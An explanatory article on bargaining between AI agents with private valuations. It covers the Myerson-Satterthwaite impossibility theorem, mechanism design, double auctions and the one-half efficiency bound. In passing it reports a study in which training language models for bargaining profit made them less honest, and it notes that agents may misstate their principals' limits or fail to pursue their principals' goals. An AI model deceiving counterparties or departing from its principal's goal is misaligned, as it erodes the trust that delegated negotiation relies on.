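# Bargaining between AI agents with private valuations: why trades fail and whether sorting by type helps

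## Bargaining through AI agents when each side's limit is private

Bilateral bargaining is negotiation between one buyer and one seller over whether to trade and at what price. Each side usually knows the worst price it would accept but can only guess the other side's. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and it matters for AI because people and firms have started using AI agents to negotiate. These agents are programs built on language models that make offers, respond to them and close deals without a human approving each step. Some of these negotiations have involved real goods and money, as in Anthropic's Project Deal of December 2025, described in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it negotiates for.

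A workshop wants a second-hand lathe and authorises its agent to pay up to $1,000. The lathe's owner authorises another agent to accept $700 or more. Neither agent knows the other's limit, or reservation value, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Any price between $700 and $1,000 leaves both principals at least as well off as no deal, and a sale makes them $300 better off in total. This $300, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, is called the gains from trade. If the owner's limit were $1,100, there would be no gains from trade, and the right result would be no deal.

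Two things can go wrong for the workshop. It can pay $990, which gives the owner $290 of the gains and leaves the workshop $10. Nothing is wasted in that case, since the lathe still goes to the party that values it more. Or the agents can fail to agree, and the whole $300 is lost. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, therefore score a bargaining agent separately on its share of the gains and on how often it closes a deal when one is possible. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, adds a loss that neither score captures, the value that delay destroys before a deal is reached. If the lathe stands idle during six weeks of haggling and would have earned $60 in that time, nobody gets the $60. A dispute cost is value that delay, litigation, conflict or breakdown destroys. In the first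 best, the benchmark used from here on, every trade with positive gains takes place without delay.

Economists call a party's private information its type. The workshop's type is the $1,000, and a litigant's would be how strong it privately knows its case to be. Both are valuation types. An agent's manner of bargaining, such as conciliatory or unyielding, is its behavioural type. The two kinds of type need not go together, since a buyer with a high limit can send an unyielding agent.

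### Why a faithful agent conceals its limit

Deals can fail even when an AI agent is loyal, tireless and good at arithmetic, because it still has a reason to hide its principal's limit. They can also fail because an agent doesn't pursue its principal's goal. Developers cannot completely specify what an agent should pursue, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that nobody can take for granted that an agent built for a goal is pursuing it.

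Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if there were no other way. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to decide when to accept an offer and when to leave, but the seller's agent could use the same figure to push the price towards $1,000 without losing the sale. The buyer's side can respond by keeping its limit secret, or it can go further and lie. In *Game Over*, the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller (2024) points out that a negotiator who invents a good alternative to the deal, and is believed, comes out ahead because the opponent then expects them to refuse anything worse than that alternative.

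A little algebra shows what this does to trade. Suppose the workshop's agent can make one final offer, *p*, and knows only that the owner's limit lies between $500 and $1,000, with every figure equally likely. The owner accepts with probability (*p* − 500)/500, and the workshop then gains 1,000 − *p*. Its expected gain is

(1,000 − *p*)(*p* − 500)/500,

which is largest at *p* = 750. An offer of $1,000 would always succeed and would earn the workshop nothing. An offer of $750 succeeds half the time and earns $250 when it does, for an average of $125. So a faithful agent offers $750 and insists that this is all it can pay. An owner with a limit of $700 sells. An owner with a limit of $800 does not, and $200 of gains go unrealised. Averaged over all possible owners, a quarter of the gains from trade is lost ($62.50 out of $250), and at no point has anyone miscalculated.

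The owner's agent, in turn, has a reason to overstate the lowest price the owner will accept. If it claims a minimum of $850, the workshop's agent claims a maximum of $800, and neither gives way, the original sale fails and the two sides lose the $300 they would have gained between them.

### The hope for cheap bargaining

A more optimistic view of what AI agents will do for private bargains starts from Ronald Coase. He argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle how much pollution there should be and who should pay whom, without a regulator. In practice they rarely do, because the bargaining costs more than it is worth. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* divides these transaction costs into "the friction of discovery, the difficulty of negotiation, and the expense of enforcement". Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the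 essay in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to cut all three drastically. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies in computing. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma posts a price for diesel vehicles to enter the street, and a delivery truck's agent works out at once whether to pay it or go round. Escrow accounts and reputation systems would handle most of the enforcement, with courts as a backstop.

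Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. People settle partly because their time is scarce, whereas agents are limited by computing power, so they can open negotiations months earlier, run many at once and continue them for longer. Agents could also elicit from their principals the detailed preferences that some sophisticated market designs require and that people find too tedious to write down. Many bargains fail today simply because nobody makes the effort to start them. The savings from using agents would be large if they arrived, and nothing in the theory of private information counts against them.

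Making bargaining easier does not guarantee that it will succeed. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, observed that some economists read the Coase theorem as a strong claim about how little government needs to do, while others think it a mere tautology. The readings differ on whether private limits count as transaction costs. If they do, the theorem holds, but agents that eliminate the costs of search and haggling have not eliminated all transaction costs. If they do not, bargaining can fail even when there are no transaction costs.

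Optimists about AI agents partly acknowledge the problem of private information. Krier lists imperfect information and strategic holdouts among the frictions that stop private deals, and hopes that new institutions built on top of the agents will deal with them. Shahidi and colleagues say that adopting agents may not make markets efficient where information is asymmetric, and expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. Kevin Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, says that agents will search, negotiate and measure faster than people can, but will still need information from others who want to be paid for it.

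In McKelvey and Page's *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (2000), pairs of people played a bargaining game with either complete or private information. The pairs with private information left significantly more value unrealised, and bargaining often broke down altogether, which the Coase theorem does not predict.

### Why more talk does not make limits believable

Even if AI agents can exchange a thousand messages at almost no cost, each still has an incentive to misstate its private limit. In the example of the asthmatic child's street, if the fumes do $3 of harm and a detour would cost the truck $5, both sides gain if the truck pays the family $4 to use the street. But the family's agent gains by claiming that the harm is greater, and the truck's agent gains by claiming that the detour is cheaper. Krier suggests cryptographic tools that would let agents communicate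 preferences without exposing the underlying data. Such tools can keep a reported number from leaking, but they cannot show that the agent reported it honestly.

In economics, cheap talk means statements that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study a buyer and a seller who may exchange such messages before the seller posts a price that she can commit to keep. They prove that the talk cannot make either party better off when a single good is for sale.

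Their worked example shows why. The buyer's value is $100 with probability 5%, $50 with probability 30% and $10 with probability 65%. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40% and otherwise zero. Without talk, she posts $50 whatever her cost, and total expected gains are $14.40. Gains are lost because buyers who value the good at $10 never trade, even when it costs the seller nothing. Suppose the buyer instead proposes a code in which he says "A" if his value is $100 or $10, and "B" if it is $50. The seller is to charge $50 after "B". After "A", she is to charge $100 if her cost is $40, and $10 if it is zero. If the buyer keeps to the code, these prices maximize her expected profit, both sides do better than without talk, and total expected gains rise to $18.30, the maximum possible (the first best).

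A buyer with a value of $50 will not honestly say "B", because he would then pay $50 and gain nothing. If he says "A" instead, he has a 60% chance of a price of $10, for an expected gain of $24. The seller can work this out too, so she ignores what he says and posts $50, an outcome that more capable agents would only reach sooner.

The result has limits that matter for AI agents because it covers only one good and one meeting, with a seller who posts prices. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser show that talk can help when there are several goods or the same parties trade repeatedly. In one of their examples, a car buyer says which colour he prefers before he learns the colour of the only car in the showroom. This raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2. Many real negotiations are more like the car example than the lathe example.

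People are also more honest than the theory assumes. In an essay on cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested parties with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. This may not help delegated bargaining, because a principal who wants the best price has reason to instruct the agent not to be so honest.

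### Three things called screening

If statements about limits aren't credible, there must be another way to distinguish a buyer with a limit of $1,000 from one with a limit of $750. This is usually called "screening by type," but people use the term for three different procedures, and whether screening reduces failed trades depends on the procedure.

In screening, one side makes offers that different types will answer differently. The lathe's owner might ask $950, then $850 a week later, then $750. A buyer with a high limit who needs the machine soon takes an early price, while a buyer with a limit of $780 has to wait for the last. Bergemann and colleagues found that the effective language-model negotiators in their tournament did something similar. A menu of options can also separate types within a single round. Eidenmüller recounts that in 2022 Walmart used a chatbot to renegotiate contracts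 with 89 suppliers, who could trade discounts or payment terms against 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination. Walmart didn't fully know what its suppliers wanted, and it used the options to find out. Neither method requires either side to believe what the other says. But an offer separates types only if turning it down means waiting or losing business, so this kind of screening causes some of the losses it might be hoped to prevent. The final offer of $750 in the earlier calculation was also a screen, since owners with limits below $750 sold their lathes and those with limits above it did not.

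In the second procedure, both parties report their limits to a platform or some other mechanism, which decides whether they trade and at what price, under rules that make honesty each party's best choice. Krier's bargaining club, in which neighbours privately enter the least they would accept from a developer, is one example. According to the revelation principle, which underlies such schemes, a designer can replace any game by asking the players for their types and carrying out what would have happened in the game, provided they trust her to do so. When only the buyer's limit is private, the seller can get the same effect by posting a menu of prices and refusing to haggle. When both limits are private, trust is harder to establish because, as Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note, the best rules make the price depend on a cost that the buyer cannot observe. Good rules can save some trades that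 haggling would lose, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that they cannot in general save all of them without outside money.

The third procedure, sorting, happens before bargaining begins and relies on outside knowledge of types. For example, a platform might know which buyers can pay at most $900 to $1,000 and which sellers would accept as little as $600 to $750, and pair them with each other. At a fixed price of $800, every pair trades immediately, and nobody needs to reveal an exact limit. The impossibility result does not apply here because it requires doubt about whether the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's, and sorting has removed that doubt.

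If the platform leaves the price to the agents, they still have to agree on a deal. Erdogan and colleagues ran bargaining games between copies of the same model. They told the agents either only that a profitable price existed or both sides' exact limits, and scored an equal split as one and a failure to agree as zero. With up to six messages, giving the exact limits raised the average score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered it for xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. Part of such a drop can come from lopsided deals rather than failures to agree, but either way, knowing the limits clearly did not ensure an equal split.

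The harder problem is how the platform learns buyers' limits. Suppose it also runs a second group, in which buyers who can pay only $750 to $850 meet cheaper sellers at a fixed price of $700. A buyer with a limit of $1,000 would save $100 by posing as one of these buyers, so if the platform asked buyers for their limits, their answers would again be cheap talk. The platform needs evidence of a buyer's limit that a buyer with a different limit could not produce, and buyers must be willing to share it.

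## Why no bargaining rules secure every worthwhile trade

A platform with no evidence of buyers' limits can still choose the rules under which agents bargain. It can let the agents haggle, collect one sealed offer from each, or ask both for their limits and compute a price. None of these rules is sure to secure every worthwhile trade, because of the impossibility theorem in Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible good, and it depends on certain premises.

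### The premises

The two limits must be private, meaning that each side knows only the range of the other's possible limits and how likely each one is. They must also be independent, meaning that neither limit carries information about the other. Two dealers who watch the same resale market would not have independent limits, because a high limit on one side makes a high limit on the other more likely. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny (1992) in which such correlation changes the result.

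The impossibility result also assumes that both parties care only about their average gain in money. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that every worthwhile trade can take place if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if the deal changes their wealth enough to affect what they would pay. These conditions probably fit a family selling its house better than a firm buying one lathe.

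The impossibility result requires the ranges of possible values and costs to overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile. The ranges did not overlap in the sorted groups described earlier, so a fixed price worked there. The result also requires every figure within each range to have some chance of occurring. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example without this second condition, in which the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then secures the only worthwhile trade, between the $1 seller and the $3 buyer. But if every figure in between has even a small chance of occurring, no rule secures every worthwhile trade.

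The other premises concern the rules. Rules are incentive compatible if neither side can gain by misreporting its limit when it expects the other to report truthfully. This premise assumes that neither party can prove its limit, so either can pretend to have a different one, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University.

Rules are individually rational if no type expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out. A buyer judges this knowing his own limit but not yet the seller's. The premise matters because Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that make honesty a best choice, secure every worthwhile trade and need no outside money. But under their rules some types can expect to lose by taking part, and would walk away if they could.

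The last premise is budget balance, which means the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that letting the platform keep some of the money does not change which trades are possible. Changing that requires money from outside.

If all these premises hold, some worthwhile trades must fail.

### From honest reports to every kind of bargaining

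The theorem is of interest mainly because it also covers platforms that don't ask agents for their limits. AI agents can exchange offers, arguments, threats and draft contracts in any order and at any length, and nobody could check all those procedures one by one. The revelation principle, mentioned earlier, makes checking each one unnecessary, and its proof is short.

Suppose two agents negotiate by exchanging up to a thousand messages, and each follows a strategy that is best for its principal given the other's strategy. A strategy specifies what the agent will write after every possible exchange, for each limit its principal might have. Now suppose a trusted mediator replaces the negotiation. Each principal privately tells the mediator its limit. The mediator uses the agents' strategies to work out the conversation they would have had with those limits, then carries out any deal they would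 have reached.

The workshop would not gain by telling the mediator $900 when its limit is $1,000. It would get the deal that its agent would have reached by bargaining as if the limit were $900. But the agent could have bargained that way in the original negotiation, and if that had given the workshop a better result, the agent's strategy would not have been the best one. Myerson (2007) writes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that "nobody can gain by lying to himself". Honesty is therefore a best choice with the mediator, and the outcome is the same as in the original negotiation.

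So if no rules based on honest reports can secure every worthwhile trade, no conversation can either, however long it runs. According to the Ohio State University notes, the principle assumes that the mediator sticks to the rules even after learning both limits, and that running the rules costs nothing. Real platforms may not meet either assumption, but the theorem still applies to them, because a mediator who cannot keep promises can do less than one who can.

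Economists long treated the mediator as a device for proofs. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), delegation to AI now puts something similar into practice, because each principal reports its type to a proxy, which then plays the game. The principal reports honestly when the proxy is loyal, meaning that the proxy picks the available action that is best for the principal. If an agent bargains as well as possible for a buyer with a limit of $1,000, the buyer has no reason to claim a limit of $900.

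### Why honesty costs more than the trades are worth

Myerson illustrates the problem with two types on each side. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile in three of them. The gain is $100 when the $0 seller meets the $100 buyer, and $20 when the $0 seller meets the $20 buyer or the $80 seller meets the $100 buyer. If every worthwhile trade took place, the gain would average $35 across the four combinations.

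A mediator might ask the seller for her cost and the buyer for his valuation, then set the price halfway between them. A seller who truthfully reported a cost of $0 would sell for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, and make $30 on average. She would make more by lying. If she claimed a cost of $80, she would sell only half the time, but for $90, and would make $45 on average.

Changing the prices cannot solve this. For every worthwhile trade to take place, the $80 seller must sell half the time, and she must receive at least $80 on average when she does, or she would not take part. A $0 seller who imitates her would therefore make at least $40 on average, so the rules must let the $0 seller make at least that much by being honest. The same applies to the $100 buyer. If he posed as the $20 buyer, he would get the object half the time for no more than $20 on average, so he too must make at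 least $40 by being honest.

Each of these two types occurs half the time. On average, the rules must therefore leave the seller and the buyer at least $20 each, or $40 in total, but the trades produce only $35.

A type's information rent is what it must earn for not imitating another type. Reducing these rents means making imitation less profitable by letting some worthwhile trades fail. Suppose the two kinds of trade worth $20 take place only with probability *q*. Average rents fall to 40*q*, and average gains fall to 25 + 10*q*. The gains cover the rents only if *q* is at most 5/6. Myerson shows that rules with *q* = 5/6 exist. Under these rules, a worthwhile trade fails in one encounter in twelve, and gains average $33.33 instead of $35.

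In those failures, the mediator refuses the trade even though both reports are honest and it knows the two sides could gain $20 in total. If the parties expected the mediator to allow the trade anyway, the $0 seller and the $100 buyer would go back to lying.

### The general inequality

The same accounting works when the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* can each take any value in a range. A buyer whose value is slightly above *v* can imitate a buyer with value *v* and get the same trades at the same prices, with each trade worth slightly more to him. So his expected gain must exceed the lower-value buyer's by at least the difference in their values times the lower-value buyer's probability of trading. The lower-value buyer can also imitate him, which puts an upper bound on the difference in their expected gains. For very small differences in value the two bounds coincide, so a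 buyer's expected gain rises with his value at a rate equal to his probability of trading. Likewise, as a seller's cost falls, her expected gain rises at a rate equal to her probability of trading.

Every trade given to a buyer with value *v* thus raises the rents of all buyers with higher values. Let *G*(*v*) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most *v*, and *g*(*v*) the density at *v*, which measures how likely values close to *v* are. The extra rent per trade is (1 − *G*(*v*))/*g*(*v*), where 1 − *G*(*v*) is the probability of a higher value. Subtracting this rent from *v* gives the buyer's virtual value. Similarly, a trade with a seller of cost *c* raises the rents of all sellers with lower costs, so her virtual cost is *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*), where *F* and *f* are defined for the seller's cost as *G* and *g* are for the buyer's value.

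Let *q*(*v*, *c*) be the probability that a buyer and seller with these limits trade, and let E stand for the average over all possible pairs. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that all incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced rules satisfy

E[ ( {*v* − (1 − *G*(*v*))/*g*(*v*)} − {*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)} ) × *q*(*v*, *c*) ] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the total gains minus the rents. It equals the expected gain of the buyer with the lowest value plus that of the seller with the highest cost, the two types that earn no rents. If it is negative, at least one of them expects to lose and will stay out. Conversely, if a plan for who trades satisfies the inequality, and a higher buyer value or lower seller cost never makes trade less likely, then there are prices at which both sides will take part and report their values and costs truthfully.

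To test the first best, set *q* to 1 whenever *v* exceeds *c* and to 0 otherwise. The left-hand side then simplifies to

−∫ (1 − *G*(*t*)) *F*(*t*) d*t*,

where *t* runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. At each price *t*, the term inside the integral is the probability that the buyer would pay more than *t* and the seller would accept less. If the ranges overlap, that probability is positive, so the whole expression is negative and the first best is impossible.

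The integral without its minus sign is the smallest subsidy that would make the first best possible. If values and costs share the same range, this subsidy equals the first-best gains from trade, so the two sides' rents add up to twice those gains.

### Values and costs between 0 and 1

In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost can each be anything from 0 to 1 (in thousands of dollars, say), with every figure equally likely. A buyer with value *v* has a probability *v* of meeting a seller whose cost is lower, and the gap between them is then *v*/2 on average. The expected first-best gains from trade are *v*²/2 for this buyer, and 1/6 when averaged over all values of *v*.

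If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. To keep the buyer honest, the buyer's expected gain must rise at the rate *v*, so it must be at least *v*²/2. This averages 1/6, which is the whole of the expected gains from trade. By the same calculation, the seller must also receive 1/6. Together they must receive 1/3, but trade generates only 1/6, so someone else must provide the other 1/6.

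The rules are easy to write with an outside sponsor. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and the sponsor makes up the difference. Nobody can improve their own price by lying, because that price depends only on the other side's report. For the lathe, the workshop would pay $700, the owner would receive $1,000, and the sponsor would lose $300. Over many such trades, the sponsor would lose as much as they were all worth.

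Without a sponsor, the general inequality requires the buyer's virtual value, 2*v* − 1, minus the seller's virtual cost, 2*c*, to average at least zero over completed trades. This difference equals 2(*v* − *c*) − 1, so the gap between value and cost must average at least 1/2 in those trades. If every worthwhile trade took place (the first best), the gap would average only 1/3. With limits between $0 and $1,000, the buyer's limit must exceed the seller's by at least $500 on average in completed deals, whatever procedure the agents use.

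Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average gap while sacrificing the least gains. If only pairs with a gap of at least *k* trade, the average gap among them is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which equals 1/2 when *k* = 1/4. So the second best, the most that any rules can secure, allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The probability of trade is then (3/4)²/2 = 9/32. Multiplying by the average gap of 1/2 gives expected gains of 9/64, which is 27/32 of the first best, or about 84%.

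Seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades fail under these rules. They are the least valuable ones, so only 5/32 of the gains are lost. The loss can be much larger under other distributions, and Liu and colleagues prove that it can come close to half of the gains but never exceeds half.

A platform that maximizes its own profit restricts trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that in this example the most profitable rules allow trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Total gains then fall to 1/12, half of what they would be if every worthwhile trade happened, and the platform keeps half of this 1/12.

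### How sealed offers reach the second best

The second best can be reached without a mediator who collects limits. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a much simpler procedure, now usually called a double auction, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they do not trade.

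If both sides submitted their true limits, every worthwhile trade would take place, but neither has reason to do so. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's introduction for the general public, gives the example of Erika, who may sell her piano to Peter. If she asks slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses the sale only when she would have made almost nothing on it, and otherwise she gets a better price.

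How far should each side go? Suppose that a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Asking prices are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If a buyer raises his bid *b* by a tiny amount, he wins a few more sales, each worth *v* − *b* to him. He also pays half of the increase on every sale he would have won anyway, which means all asking prices from 1/4 up to *b*. The two effects balance when

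*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2,

which gives a bid of 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for a seller facing such buyers gives back the asking price assumed at the start. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Economists call it the linear equilibrium because prices rise in a straight line with limits.

The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, as in the second best. With limits between $0 and $1,000, the workshop bids $750 for the lathe, the owner asks about $717, and they trade at about $733. If the workshop's limit were $600 and the owner's $400, the bid would be $483 and the asking price $517, so they would not trade and would miss out on $200 of gains.

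This simple procedure matches the theoretical maximum partly by luck. The double auction has many other equilibria, some with very little trade. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) shows that for most beliefs the parties might hold about each other's limits, the equilibria of such auctions fall short of the second best.

### What more intelligent agents could change

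These calculations put no limit on computing power, and the theorem already assumes that the parties find their best strategies without effort and never make mistakes. More capable agents may come closer to the second best than people do, because they can avoid blunders and may be better at settling on a good equilibrium when there are several. In the example, this would bring them closer to 27/32 of the gains, but not above it.

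Intelligence could help if it let an agent predict the other side's limit, say from public accounts or past purchases. It would help by making the limit less private, but some worthwhile trades would still fail as long as the two sides' remaining ranges of possible limits overlapped.

Less sophisticated agents may face the same limit. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied traders who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. The revelation principle fails for these traders, but if the designer can use only rules that make honesty a best choice for them, none of those rules secures every worthwhile trade.

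People who can talk before bidding sometimes beat the bound. Valley, Thompson and colleagues observed this in a double auction, especially when people talked face to face, and found that the pairs did it by coordinating their bids (*How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games*).

AI agents could do better still if they always submitted their principals' true limits. In a double auction between two such agents, every worthwhile trade would take place. Banning false statements would not be enough to ensure this. An agent that shades its offer to $750 and says nothing about its limit has not lied, but the trade can still fail.

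In the double auction with limits between $0 and $1,000, a principal does better with an agent that shades its bids than with one that bids the true limit, whether or not the other side is honest. If both agents are honest, each principal gains about $83 on average. But against a seller who asks for her exact cost, the buyer's best bid is two-thirds of his limit, which raises his average gain to $111 and cuts the seller's to $37. If both sides shade as in the linear equilibrium, each gains about $70, which is less than if both were honest, but a principal who alone returned to honest bidding would make only about $53.

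Training could push agents the same way. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training language models to earn more from bargaining made them stronger negotiators but less honest. Training the buyer and the seller together produced aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller rather than an even split of the gains, and total gains fell below those of the untrained models. A company that selects its agents by how much money they bring in could therefore end up with dishonest agents without intending to.

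A mix of honest and strategic agents can realise more gains from trade, but the honest agents' principals may not benefit. *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (Saran, 2011) shows that a designer can take money from traders who always report truthfully and use it to subsidise additional trades among the strategic ones. To secure the largest possible gains, the designer must take everything the honest traders would have gained. Principals who foresaw this would be unlikely to choose honest agents.

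Under ordinary rules the prospects are better. Saran (2012), in *How Naiveté improves efficiency in trading with preplay communication*, finds that when some traders in a double auction with prior talk are honest, the strategic traders misrepresent less and total gains rise. But honest traders do not always help. Possajennikov and Saran, in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, examined cases with two possible limits on each side. In some of these cases, every gain can be realised when all traders are strategic. Adding honest traders removes that possibility in theory, but it did not reduce the gains in their experiment.

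If a platform admitted only agents that bid the limit they have been given, a principal would have a reason to lie to its own agent. A workshop with a limit of $1,000 that wants to bid $667 can tell its agent that the limit is $667, and the agent will bid that amount. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* proves more generally that no restriction on an agent can change what the agent does, keep its principal truthful and preserve the agent's full capability all at once. Unless the agent can learn the limit from something the principal cannot falsify, the principals are still bargaining with private limits, and the theorem applies to what they tell their agents.

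## How much trade is lost, and which changes to the rules recover it

The share of gains that even the best rules must sacrifice depends on which limits are likely. It is about 16% when every limit between $0 and $1,000 is equally likely. Until 2026, nobody knew how large it could get. Researchers had proved that the second best always secures at least 31.7% of first-best gains, and in their worst example it secured at most 73.6%. Liu and colleagues settled the question by proving that the second best always secures at least half of first-best gains, and sometimes barely more.

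### How the one-half proof works

Second-best rules can be very complicated, so the proof shows that good enough rules exist without writing them down. It first replaces the ban on outside money with a penalty. In a trading plan's score, each dollar that outsiders would have to put in counts as a loss of α dollars, and each dollar left over counts as a gain of α dollars. For each α, there is a highest score that any plan can reach, and the second best equals the lowest of these highest scores. It is therefore enough to find, for every α, a plan that scores at least half of the first-best gains.

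Suppose the seller's possible costs are fixed and an opponent chooses the probability of each buyer value. A theorem about zero-sum games lets the planner look for a single plan that scores well enough whichever probabilities the opponent chooses. The score is a weighted average over buyer values, so the plan only has to pass one test for each value.

Liu and colleagues build the plan by working up from the lowest buyer value. Each buyer starts with the same trades as the buyer just below him. If he fails his test, they add trades with the cheapest remaining sellers until he passes. They stop there because more trades would raise the information rents of the buyers above him. The procedure would get stuck if the next seller cost more in rents than she added in gains. They prove by contradiction that this never happens. If it happened for some list of seller costs, there would be a shortest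 such list, but they show that the procedure would then also get stuck on a list one step shorter.

The market that loses half of its gains is unusual because nearly all its sellers have costs near the top of the range and nearly all its buyers have values near the bottom. Almost every meeting should therefore end without a deal. A few sellers have a cost of exactly zero, and equally few buyers have the highest possible value. The best rules allow trade only if one of these extreme types takes part. Agents that can open thousands of negotiations at almost no cost might produce a similar market, with a few good deals among many hopeless meetings.

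Losses are smaller in more ordinary markets. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) assume that among buyers willing to pay a given price, the proportion whose value lies just above it never falls as the price rises. An even spread of values meets this condition. The second best then achieves at least 72.5% of first-best gains, whatever the distribution of sellers' costs. When each side has only two possible limits, the second best achieves at least 8/9 (about 89%) of first-best gains. In Myerson's example, it achieves $33.33 out of $35, or about 95%.

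### What simple procedures secure

The second-best rules depend on the exact distributions of both limits, so a platform may prefer something simpler. It could post a price of $500 and let each agent accept or refuse. If limits are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, a quarter of meetings end in a trade, and the two limits in those trades are $500 apart on average. Gains therefore average $125 per meeting, or 75% of the first-best $167.

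A final offer by one side produces the same expected gains as the posted price. In thousands of dollars, a buyer with limit *v* offers *v*/2, the seller accepts with probability *v*/2, and the gap between their limits averages 3*v*/4 when she does. Expected gains are therefore 3*v*²/8, which averages 1/8 over all buyers, and the buyers get two-thirds of them. But the two procedures lose different trades. A workshop with a limit of $900 and an owner with a limit of $600 cannot trade at the posted price. If the workshop makes the offer, it offers $450 and loses every owner with a higher limit.

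With a posted price, each agent does best by accepting any price better than its limit, whatever the other side does. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Hagerty and Rogerson that only posted prices, including prices drawn at random, have this property when the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays and nobody can lose by taking part. Choosing the price is difficult. If the seller's median cost is no higher than the buyer's median value, any price between the two medians secures at least half of first-best gains, according to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026). Without that condition, no posted price guarantees any particular share, even if the platform knows the distributions of both cost and value.

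For example, suppose buyers' values and sellers' costs range from $0 to $20. Each time the price rises by a dollar, the chance that the buyer would pay it falls by a factor of about 2.7, and the chance that the seller would accept it rises by the same factor. These changes cancel out, so the same small share of pairs would trade at any price, and no price achieves more than a tenth of the possible gains from trade.

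Another simple rule, the random-offerer rule, tosses a coin to decide which side makes the final offer. It always secures at least half of what the second best does, as Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) recall in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*. Together with the one-half bound, that guarantees a quarter of first-best gains, but proofs that compare the rule directly with the first best give a higher guarantee. Jo's *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (July 2026) raised that guarantee slightly to 1/π, or 31.8%, and constructed a market in which the rule secures only about 46%. An AI-guided search had earlier found a market in which it secures 48%.

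By October the range of possible values for the rule's worst case had narrowed. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) constructs markets in which the rule secures less than 43.7%, and cites a proof by Bei, Wu and Zhou that the rule never secures less than 1/e, or 36.8%. The exact worst case is still unknown, but it is below the 50% that the best rules guarantee.

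A platform may also care about how the gains are divided. Babaioff and colleagues show that requiring both sides to have equal expected gains in money can destroy nearly all the gains from trade. They propose instead that each side get the same fraction of what it could expect if the rules favoured it alone. If the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's value is equally likely to be any amount up to $1,000, a price of $200 gives both sides 64% of that maximum and keeps 96% of the total gains. In general, tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which side the rules favour meets this standard and secures at least half of the second best. No rule that meets the standard can guarantee more.

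### Which premises a platform can change

Better procedures can bring agents closer to the second best. To get beyond it, a platform has to remove one of the theorem's premises.

When the two sides' ranges do not overlap, as in the sorted groups described earlier, a posted price can secure every trade, but the platform still has to stop one side from dictating terms. Suppose owners' limits lie between $0 and $1,000 and workshops' limits between $1,200 and $2,200. A price of $1,100 suits everyone. But a workshop with a limit of $1,500 that can make one final offer will propose $750, and a quarter of owners will refuse. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, show that separate ranges are enough to secure every trade only if the gap between them is large. If the gap is small, the two sides also need similar bargaining power. In the example, the lowest workshop limit would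 have to be $2,000 for every final offer to succeed.

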